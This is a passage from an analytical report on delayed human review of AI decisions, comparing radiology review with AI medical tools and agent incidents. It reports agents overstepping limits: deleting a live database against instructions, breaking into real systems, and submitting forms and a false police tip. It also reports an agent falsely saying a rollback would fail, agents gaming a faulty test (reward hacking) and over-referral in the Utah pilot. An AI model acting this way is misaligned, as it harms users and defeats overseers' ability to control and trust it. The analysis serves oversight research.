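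Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, made 500 changes to working programs, each of which altered something the documentation promised while every existing test still passed. A developer who looked only at the test results would have missed all 500. In one example, a program that should have given credit only for exact answers also gave credit for similar ones, which changed the meaning of its scores. The study tested AI monitors on these changes, not people. None of the eight models scored above 0.73 out of 1 on any of the study's measures for this task, so handing the review to another AI system doesn't remove the problem.

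#### Tired reviewers

The eight university tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed for three months could not have read all 2,493 interactions the AI assistant had with students during the term, and they skipped most of those beyond the required minimum. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, which comes to about 480 for the group over twelve weeks. That is roughly a fifth of the interactions if each was a separate conversation.

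The tutors called the work "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore", and one eventually didn't want to read any more. They brought up the task less and less often in their weekly meetings. They did not find the total workload excessive, but they complained that the work was repetitive and that they couldn't tell whether it did any good.

Late in the study, the researchers gave the tutors a filter for choosing which conversations to review, and most tutors liked it because they could pick the more interesting ones. This probably made them more attentive, but it would be a poor way to estimate the assistant's error rate, because tutors would miss errors in the dull conversations they skipped. The researchers also let tutors message a student directly about a mistake, although the student couldn't reply. Faas and colleagues studied the quality of the tutors' work but did not measure how many errors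 the tutors caught, so the idea that boredom leads to missed errors is plausible but untested here.

Frequent requests for approval seem to have a similar effect. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly approve an agent's next step stop paying close attention. This happens even when review is immediate, so checking earlier won't necessarily catch more errors. Ruutiainen and colleagues found that errors rose at the end of a night shift among first readers, which is only indirect evidence about reviewers.

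#### When the agent writes the account

A radiologist who rereads a scan in the morning has the same images the resident had, which the resident can't have changed, while a person who reads an agent's own summary sees only what the agent included. Most of the important errors in Nottingham were findings the resident had left out, and checking an agent's summary is like checking those reports without opening the scans.

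Suppose an agent analyses a customer survey and drops every incomplete response. If most of those came from older customers, the results describe a younger group than the one surveyed. The agent might write in its summary that it "cleaned the data", which is true but would alert almost nobody to the problem.

Agents' summaries can also be false. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which agents' stated reasoning did not match what drove their actions, and in which agents' reports concealed failures. Agents can also misstate what a tool returned. The reviewer therefore needs a record that the agent didn't write, such as a log of the commands the computer ran, the files that changed and the messages that left the system.

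Such a record can be too long to read. Sun and colleagues tried to make it manageable with a program that groups the raw evidence by activity and links each item to its source, without using an AI model to summarise it. In most of their tests, AI monitors given the organised record were better at identifying decisions that a user should check than monitors given the original material. This might also help human reviewers, who have even less time to read.

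Mitchell and colleagues conclude that reviewing outputs alone is unreliable and that people need to assess agents' actions while the agents are running. Faas and colleagues point out that nobody could have meaningfully reviewed all 2,493 interactions in real time. Both are probably right, so it matters how many errors a delayed review misses.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

A company can estimate its reviewers' detection rate by planting errors and counting how many they catch. If it hides 40 errors among an agent's logs and the reviewers catch 30, the detection rate is 75%. If the reviewers also find 60 real errors in the same logs, and they catch real errors at the same rate, then those 60 are 75% of the total. The logs therefore contained about 80 real errors, of which about 20 remain undetected.

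The calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. If reviewers caught only half of the real errors, the 60 they caught came from a total of 120, and 60 remain. The calculation is likely to underestimate the remaining errors in this way, because people can only plant kinds of errors that somebody has thought of. Reviewers may also look harder if they know they are being tested.

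An estimate based on forty planted errors is also imprecise. Catching 30 of 40 is consistent with a true detection rate of about 60% to 86%, so about 10 to 40 errors could remain. If the review caught 300 of 400, that range would narrow to 16 to 25.

Delayed review is well suited to testing with planted errors, because they can go into the reviewer's copy of the log without affecting anyone. A hospital could add old scans with known diagnoses to the morning list. Sun and colleagues' method is a good model for software. They checked that each planted change left unrelated functions alone, passed the existing tests and failed a new test written to detect it.

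A detection rate also has no clear meaning without an agreed standard for what counts as an error. The tutors in Faas and colleagues' study had no such standard, and one noticed that they had marked something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another.

A blind second reading can help estimate how many errors a review missed, without planting any. Two people check the same work without seeing each other's results. The estimated total is the product of their two error counts divided by the number of errors both found. If one reviewer finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 40 of these are the same, the estimated total is 75. The reviewers found 70 different errors between them, so about five remain.

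This estimate is too low whenever reviewers tend to miss the same things. In the low-dose CT study in Geijer and Geijer's review, one reader found on average 64 of every 100 nodules and two readers together found 79, so about 49 of these were found by both. The formula gives a total of 84, which suggests that both readers missed five nodules, but they actually missed 21. Blind second readings are still useful because they find errors that a reviewer who has seen the first answer would overlook, but the estimate of how many errors remain is only a minimum.

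The remaining check starts from later outcomes and works back to the review. A hospital can take every patient newly diagnosed with lung cancer and reopen their scans from the previous two years. A company can start from complaints, refunds and repairs, and look up what the reviewer wrote about the action that caused each one. Sun and colleagues did something similar with 100 real programming sessions. They identified decisions that had needed checking from users' later objections, then gave AI monitors only the record from before each objection. This method can reveal errors that every reviewer missed and nobody would have thought to plant, but only if someone eventually noticed the consequences. The hospital would have to wait a year and a half to count a cancer like the slowest one in Kerry.

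## Medical AI that reads or decides before a doctor checks

AI can shorten a review delay as well as create one. In early 2024, an emergency department in Northwestern Medicine, a hospital network in the Chicago area, sent a patient home with a large collapsed lung because the preliminary reading of the X-ray had missed it. An attending physician saw it on the second reading, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. An AI system had flagged the X-ray, probably within a minute or so, but researchers were testing the system without showing its flags to doctors.

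### Drafts and alarms at Northwestern

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues describe this case in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, a study that ran from November 2023 to April 2024. They mainly tested an AI model that drafts X-ray reports. The model took a median of three seconds to turn the images and a few clinical details into a full draft, which a radiologist could edit and sign. The treating doctors used the signed report, so the review was immediate.

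The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays reported with a draft to 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they had the model. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189 seconds to 160. Reporting times didn't change for radiologists who didn't use the drafts. Reviewers graded 800 reports without knowing which had started as drafts and found no significant difference in accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the reports with drafts and 16 of those without.

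These results apply only to reports that a radiologist had edited. For a typical chest X-ray, the edits amounted to about 31% of the words in the draft, and for other X-rays about 63%. Some of those edits were surely stylistic, but the study can't show what would have happened if the drafts had gone out unread. The researchers were also testing their own team's model, and several of them have patents or patent applications. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* describes a follow-up in which drafts saved 5.7 minutes per CT report, again with no change in the rate of later corrections.

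The alarm that flagged the collapsed lung was a separate program that searched the drafts for collapsed lungs that looked unexpected and serious enough to need treatment. Over eleven weeks it screened 97,651 X-rays and flagged 78, about one a day, 56 of them correctly. A flag was ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, whereas radiologists took a median of 24.5 minutes to notify the treating team. For most patients, the alarm would have saved less than half an hour. It could have helped much more in the few cases where the normal process failed. In one, doctors were investigating a ward patient for pneumonia and noticed the collapsed lung only when the patient's oxygen level dropped sharply, 11 hours after the X-ray.

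The alarm caught 24 of the 33 collapsed lungs that met the researchers' criteria, or 73%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 56% to 85%. Radiologists had described eight of the nine missed cases as small, suspected or uncertain, so the alarm may do better on the dangerous ones. But the 33 cases, like the discrepancies in the audits, don't include anything that both readers missed.

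A hospital could therefore add this alarm to its morning review but shouldn't replace the review with it. Samir Abboud, Northwestern's chief of emergency radiology and one of the researchers, similarly said, "You still need a radiologist as the gold standard," in Northwestern University's *New AI transforms radiology with speed, accuracy never seen before*.

### Aidoc's study of report drafts

Aidoc, a company that makes AI for radiology, is testing a similar drafting system called First Read. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) gives results from more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Specialist radiologists graded the finished reports without knowing which ones were written with the AI.

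| | With First Read | Without |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewers agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewers agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 3.3% | 4.8% |

On CT, this is one fewer important discrepancy for every 50 reports. If the result holds up, the drafts provide some of the benefit of a second reader before anyone has treated the patient. But the study is preliminary, and Aidoc released the figures about its own product. Differences in the mix of scans or readers could also produce a gap of two percentage points, as the audits of residents showed. First Read was still an investigational device in June, without clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (Imaging Technology News, 2026).

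Northwestern's finding of no difference in accuracy doesn't contradict Aidoc's result, because a review of 800 reports was probably too small to detect a change of one or two percentage points in either direction.

As with the residents, a high overall agreement rate can hide weaker performance on positive scans. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) describes another Aidoc tool, which looks for clots in the lungs. It matched radiologists on 97.8% of 32,501 scans at Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York. The two disagreed on 1.8% of negative scans but 6.3% of positive ones.

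### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara received European certification for an AI system that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* calls this the first regulatory clearance of its kind in breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and about 97% turn out normal, so most of the reading time goes to healthy women. Under the certificate, the AI reports the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal. At least one radiologist reads each of the others, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

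Nobody reviews the cleared mammograms individually, even later. Instead, a system called ATMON monitors each screening site as a whole. According to Vara, it tracks changes in the mammography machines, the health of the software, daily performance signals, and the rates at which the site finds cancers and recalls women for more tests. If these move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. In Baum and Laux's terms, this combines anticipatory oversight with a delayed review of the site's statistics.

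This kind of monitoring should catch a large failure much faster than a small one. The 12 German sites in Vara's main study each screened about 1,900 women a month on average, and radiologists found around six cancers per 1,000 women. Suppose the AI wrongly cleared one in ten of those cancers. An average site would then find about 10 a month instead of 11 or 12, a change smaller than the ordinary monthly variation. The site would need to screen about 64,000 women over nearly three years to have an even chance of showing a statistically significant drop. If the AI cleared half the cancers, the drop would probably be clear within a month or two.

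Vara could detect a small drop sooner by pooling data from its sites, but the average might then hide a fault at one site. The daily signals may also reveal some problems, such as a new machine whose images the AI handles poorly, long before the cancer count does.

If AI misses a woman's cancer, the error could take years to correct. She receives a normal result and has no reason to go back until her next screening, usually two years later. If the cancer causes symptoms before then, doctors call it an interval cancer, and someone may review the earlier mammogram. If not, the next screening may find it. Women also develop interval cancers after two radiologists have cleared their mammograms, so the most useful figure would be the difference in interval cancer rates between women cleared by AI and similar women cleared by radiologists.

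Vara's main study, PRAIM, can't provide that comparison. It covered 463,094 women between July 2021 and February 2023, and radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. As The Next Web points out, the study tested double reading with AI support, and the radiologists chose when to use the AI. The result is good evidence that the AI can help radiologists find cancers, but only indirect evidence about what happens when radiologists don't check the images.

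Vara presents ATMON as the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires of high-risk systems. The Next Web notes that this duty will apply to medical devices only from August 2028. National screening guidelines will determine whether programmes can use the autonomous mode, and Vara doesn't expect them to adopt it immediately.

### The debate over chest X-rays

At the Radiological Society of North America's meeting in December 2025, two radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania debated whether AI should read chest X-rays alone. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that Saurabh Jha argued that a chest X-ray is a data point, like a white blood cell count, which a machine reports without a pathologist confirming each number. For portable X-rays, he would have the AI report only the position of tubes and lines, whether the lungs contain more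 or less air than before, and whether a lung has collapsed. Radiologists would then do quality control.

The comparison works best for a patient on a ward whose doctors have plenty of other information, and less well for the Northwestern patient, who went home because of what the X-ray seemed to show. Laboratories also run control samples through their machines to catch errors that build up over time. Warren Gefter, arguing against Jha, said no sufficiently reliable system yet existed for detecting such drift in autonomous X-ray reading. Vara is trying to solve this problem for mammograms with its monitoring.

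Gefter also thought the models were too inaccurate. He gave examples of AI reports that described an artificial hip on a chest X-ray or referred to earlier scans that didn't exist. But he accepted autonomous AI for narrow tasks, such as identifying normal X-rays, or screening for tuberculosis where radiologists are scarce. He also suggested that AI could handle the findings it was most certain about and pass the rest to a radiologist, which would make safety depend on whether the AI can identify doubtful cases. His position is fairly close to Jha's, since both would let some X-rays go without a radiologist's reading.

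Amy Hong, a Stanford radiologist who judged the debate, took a middle position. In RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, Hong estimated that 15% to 20% of AI-generated reports contain a statement with no basis in the information the model received. The rate ranged from 5% to 55% across the four models Hong compared, so a hospital needs figures for the model it plans to use. These rates aren't comparable with residents' major discrepancy rates, because many unsupported statements would do no harm. Hong expected the problem to be solved very soon but wanted clear rules on who is legally responsible when AI misses something.

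In an informal RSNA poll, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha. Audience members suggested that wide-ranging autonomous reading of chest X-rays could be 20 years away. That estimate looks much too long, given that Vara got its certificate for a narrower task only nine months later.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has planned a gradual move from immediate to delayed review. In January 2026, the state waived some of its rules so that an AI system made by Doctronic could renew prescriptions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The AI checks a prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It can't prescribe controlled drugs, start a new medicine or change the treatment.

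Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals, each month |

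Other accounts give different numbers. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample only 10% of cases in phase two. If so, about nine in ten patients would get no later check, which would make that phase a much weaker test of delayed review.

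The trial was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare. In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

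The 97% figure favors the AI because only cases that the first doctor had questioned went to a second doctor. That doctor might have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and relied on information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a problem the AI hadn't asked about. However, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The state has also started an independent evaluation.

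If these rates roughly held in phase two and 1,000 patients each made one request, about 720 renewals would go straight to a pharmacy. A doctor reviewing them later would want more information on about 65, and for about 22, neither of two doctors would approve the renewal. Most of these would probably do little harm. After about three months of the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic's analyses rated no disagreement as worse than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers did find weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the system.

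The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. Unnecessary referrals can cause harm, because a patient who waits for a renewal may run out of medicine. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more requests. However, in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Utah's AI office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. If Doctronic does make the AI less cautious, the 91% agreement rate may no longer apply, and doctors would again need to check its decisions for a while before prescriptions are issued.

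Phase three would leave most renewals unreviewed. If ten renewals in a month were seriously wrong, a 5% random sample would have about a 60% chance of missing all of them, and a 10% sample about a 35% chance. A patient could also finish a 30-day supply before the monthly review. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a doctor before handing over the medicine.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the state made it. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor may need to adjust the dose or look for side effects. The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because a doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached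 a pharmacy, a reason that will no longer apply once phase two begins.

The state has since removed one drug from the approved list, set up a working group with the board and extended the approach to other treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three new trials, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription renewals and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) reports that the acne trial, run by Nolla Health, also has three stages of physician review. A first prescription is probably riskier than a renewal, because no doctor has yet chosen the drug or seen how the patient responds to it.

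### Harm before the later check

None of these results measures how much harm patients suffer between an autonomous AI decision and a later human check. Radiologists signed the reports at Northwestern and in Aidoc's study, PRAIM tested AI as support for radiologists, and Utah's published figures come from the phase when doctors approve every renewal first.

Utah's second phase could provide the first such measurement if doctors do review all 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. The state would need to know when the AI issued each renewal, when the patient collected the medicine and when a doctor's correction reached the patient. It would also need to follow the patients, because the agreement requires Doctronic to report only the harm it learns of, and a patient hospitalised with a drug reaction may never tell the company.

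Even then, 1,000 patients would be too few to show that serious harm is rare. If none were seriously harmed, the true rate could still be about 30 per 10,000, roughly twelve times the rate of adverse outcomes in Seoul. A fair test would also follow similar patients who wait for a doctor to renew their prescriptions, and count any harm from running out of medicine.

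## Incidents in which AI agents acted before anyone checked

Outside medicine, AI agents have acted on live systems well before a person checked what they had done. The evidence comes from separate incidents, so it can show how long an error went uncorrected and what resulted, but little about how often errors happen. Four cases are dated precisely enough to compare with the hospital figures.

| | Deleted database | Break-in during a security test | Visa applications | False murder tip |
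|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | July 2025 | January 2026 | One in May 2026, 19 in August | 18 July 2026 |
| What the agent did | Deleted a user's live data | Gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system | Filed 20 applications with the US State Department | Sent an invented tip to a Philadelphia police website |
| Who noticed | The user | Staff at the AI company | The company's reviewers | The company's reviewers |
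| How long it stood | User recovered the data the day he reported the loss | Six to eight months before discovery | Four to five months for the first, one to two for the rest | 81 days |
| What could be undone | The deletion | Not the intrusion itself | Probably everything, as officials had processed none | Nothing needed undoing, as the tip never reached investigators |
| Main known cost | A refund and lost time | A search of 481 million records | Officials' time | Police time |

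The typical wait for a final report in Seoul was about nine hours, and the false tip stood for more than 200 times as long.

### The deleted database

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software for its users. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was using it during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the program. He had instructed the agent to show him every proposed change before making it (SFist, 2025). The agent deleted his production database, which held the live data, without asking.

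Lemkin had therefore asked for immediate review. But his rule was only in the agent's instructions, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data.

The agent then wrongly told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself. His posts, which LatestLY reproduces, date both the complaint and the successful rollback to 18 July. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered a refund. The company began separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

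The damage could easily have been worse, because a user who believed the agent's false account of the error might have given up on data that was still recoverable. A false account can therefore do more harm than the error itself.

### The false tip and the visa applications

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by the company's Claude models. The models ran commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that should have required a fee or an access token, and avoided limits on one of their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the real-world impact minimal.

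One of the submitted forms was a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The site's records show the tip marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

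Anthropic's reviewers may have found the tip some time before that. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company began reviewing transcripts, the records of what a model did during a task, in July. It looked first for incidents as serious as the security breaches it had already found, and only later for milder ones. That order is sensible when there is too much to read, but it left cases like the tip until late. Screening on the police website, which Anthropic didn't control, kept the tip harmless.

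The visa applications also seem to have done no lasting harm, again because of how the recipient handled them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that all 20 were still unprocessed when reviewers found them. Fortune describes what appears to be the same episode, in which the model submitted the forms instead of stopping beforehand. The reviewers had months to correct the error because the government queue was slow, but they might have had only minutes if the agency had decided applications automatically.

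A reviewer who had noticed the May application within two months could have changed the test and probably prevented the other 19. A late review in radiology leaves one patient's error uncorrected, but here it also let the agent repeat the error.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring reliably catches this behaviour. According to Rijo, the company says the new tools blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about these cases, so a new kind of error would be a harder test.

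### Security tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The January break-in went unnoticed for longest. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. If the people running the tests also thought the models had no internet access, they had little reason to check the transcripts quickly.

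Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found this set, which contained the January incident, in August while assembling files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

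The incidents also interrupted other work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped some training, its own tests of unreleased models and outside security testing of those models.

### How an agent differs from a resident on nights

Replit's agent could delete the database without anyone's agreement, whereas a resident only advises the emergency doctor. In the two cases involving forms, the organisation that received the form came closest to the emergency doctor's role, but it had never agreed to check Anthropic's work.

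Agents also do far more overnight than radiology residents do. Nottingham's residents together read about 47 scans a night, whereas Anthropic runs a single test task hundreds or thousands of times, according to Park (2026), a Korean summary of the October report. People can't review that much work. At a minute each, the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would take one person about 85 years of full-time work. Claude can review that volume, but a model may miss the same things as the related model it is checking. Pairs of radiologists also tend to miss the same findings, even though they trained separately.

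Copies of one model can repeat the same mistake, whereas eleven residents will make a variety of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website in four separate runs. The August visa applications look like another example. Repetition multiplies the harm done before a review, but it also gives the reviewer more chances to notice the problem.

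### Errors that spread from one agent to another

A resident's misreading can mislead later doctors but usually affects only one patient, while an agent's error can enter a shared record that many other agents read and copy. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads in this way.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Of those that saw in the shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

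Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the code six neighbours had written in the previous round. One planted agent in each network cheated every time. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

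The results on correction matter most for delayed review. In one experiment, 68% of agents still copied a cheat when the record included a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance, down from 96%. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled as rejected by the reviewer.

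A morning reviewer could therefore catch almost every error and still not stop the errors from spreading. Removing the bad work from the shared record would probably limit the spread more than marking it as wrong, since agents rarely cheated when the record was empty and they had not been told that passing the tests was enough.

Warnings reduced cheating, especially when the record didn't already show the cheat as accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated when the record showed it as accepted. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings from honest agents and 30% without them.

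Switching to a fresh agent may help too. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

These percentages probably don't carry over to ordinary office work. Honest code could never pass the faulty test, which made cheating unusually tempting, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The networks used only one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5, tested outside the networks, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Even in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it. An honest mistake, such as a wrong figure in a shared spreadsheet, might also spread differently, because an agent gains nothing by copying it.

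### Where the comparison favours AI

Investigators can search an agent's past work much faster than a hospital can reread its scans. At University Hospital Kerry, more than a year passed between the first warning to the government and the report on 46,234 reread scans. Anthropic searched about ten thousand times as many transcripts in weeks. It checked most of them only quickly, for signs of internet access, whereas radiologists reread every scan in Kerry. But a transcript can show the steps that led to an error, while a hospital usually has only the resident's conclusion.

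A company can also stop its agents almost immediately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the program detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic could also cut internet access for all its internal tests at once. A hospital that discovered a serious problem with its night readings could not stop as easily, because patients would still need scans that night.

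Corrections to an AI model can spread as quickly as its mistakes. If Anthropic corrects a model, every new copy has the correction, whereas a hospital has to teach the same lesson to each new group of residents. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make this kind of behaviour less likely, but the change could fail or cause a different problem.

Some of an agent's errors are also easier to reverse than a patient's injury, such as a perforated bowel. Lemkin recovered his database with a rollback. This advantage applies to data with a backup, but much less to a message that someone has already read.

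Researchers can measure how often a model goes wrong by putting it in the same situation many times. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times. In nine of those runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

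### What the incident records leave out

Nine of 43 runs is 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The 21% is one of the few figures from these incidents that give a rate. But the exercise was about hacking, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. The rate for an agent sorting bug reports is therefore surely much lower.

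No incident rate can be calculated from Anthropic's October report, which, as Rijo points out, gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts isn't a usable rate either, because many of those transcripts came from tests in which the model had no internet access and couldn't have affected anyone. One "incident" can also cover several runs, as with the four attacks on the same website.

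According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company's monitoring found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can require hundreds. At a rate of 0.01%, a task with 100 completions would have about a 1% chance of at least one circumvention, if each completion was equally likely to go wrong. Like the discrepancy rates in the hospital audits, these figures include only what the reviewer noticed.

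Public records also favour dramatic cases. Lemkin had a large audience for his complaint, and a false murder tip is likely to attract press coverage. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes the New York Times describing Anthropic's agents as "acting on their own", which leaves out that the company had told one of them to carry out tasks on random webpages. An agent that assigns a fault to the wrong engineer is unlikely to make the news, though such errors may well be more common and do more harm in total.

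Most of the 2026 cases come from companies' tests because reviewers looked there first. Park notes that none of the cases in the October report involved customer data, as far as Anthropic knows. Anthropic was still extending its review to its own everyday use of Claude when it published the report, so it is too early to draw conclusions about ordinary use from these cases, including whether customers' agents behave better.

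Incident records can also be wrong about harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a public database of AI incidents. Its AI-generated entry on the Replit case, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had recovered the data by then. A count of irreversible harms based on that database would wrongly include this case.

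Mandatory reporting could make the records more complete. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the White House responded to Anthropic's disclosures with a reporting mandate. But companies can't report errors they haven't noticed. Anthropic's first search missed the January break-in, which might still be unknown if staff hadn't been gathering files for METR.

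## How long review can wait

The false murder tip went uncorrected for 81 days and did no lasting harm, but a patient with a perforated bowel may need an error corrected before morning. A single deadline for all delayed reviews would therefore be needlessly strict for some errors and dangerously loose for others. A simple formula can help set a deadline for each kind of error.

### The share of errors that end in harm

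Let p be the chance that an action contains an error that will do harm unless someone corrects it. Let d be the detection rate and T the review delay. Recovery windows vary between errors, so let F(T) be the chance that an error's window has closed by time T.

A correction prevents the harm only if the reviewer notices the error (probability d) and the window is still open (probability 1 − F(T)). If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is d(1 − F(T)). All the other errors end in harm:

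Share of errors that end in harm = 1 − d(1 − F(T))

Multiplying this share by p and by the number of actions gives the number of harmful errors.

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, 1% of them wrong, and a reviewer notices 80% of the errors. Suppose also that recovery windows have a half-life of 24 hours, so half have closed after one day and three quarters after two. These inputs are all illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

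The agent makes 100 errors. After nine hours, the median wait for a final report in Seoul, the windows for 77 of them are still open. The reviewer notices about 62 of those 77, and the other 38 of the 100 end in harm. The table repeats the calculation for other delays, a better reviewer and a much shorter window.

| Review delay | 24-hour half-life, d = 80% | 24-hour half-life, d = 90% | 1-hour half-life, d = 80% | 1-hour half-life, d = 90% |
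|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 hour | 22 | 13 | 60 | 55 |
| 9 hours | 38 | 31 | Nearly 100 | Nearly 100 |
| 24 hours | 60 | 55 | 100 | 100 |

(Errors that end in harm, out of 100.)

With the 24-hour half-life, cutting the review delay from nine hours to one prevents 16 harms, but removing the last hour prevents only two more. The remaining 20 harms come from errors the reviewer never noticed, which faster review would not prevent. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors would halve that number.

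With the one-hour half-life, only one window in 512 is still open after nine hours, so the reviewer's skill hardly matters. Even a one-hour delay lets 60 of the 100 errors do harm.

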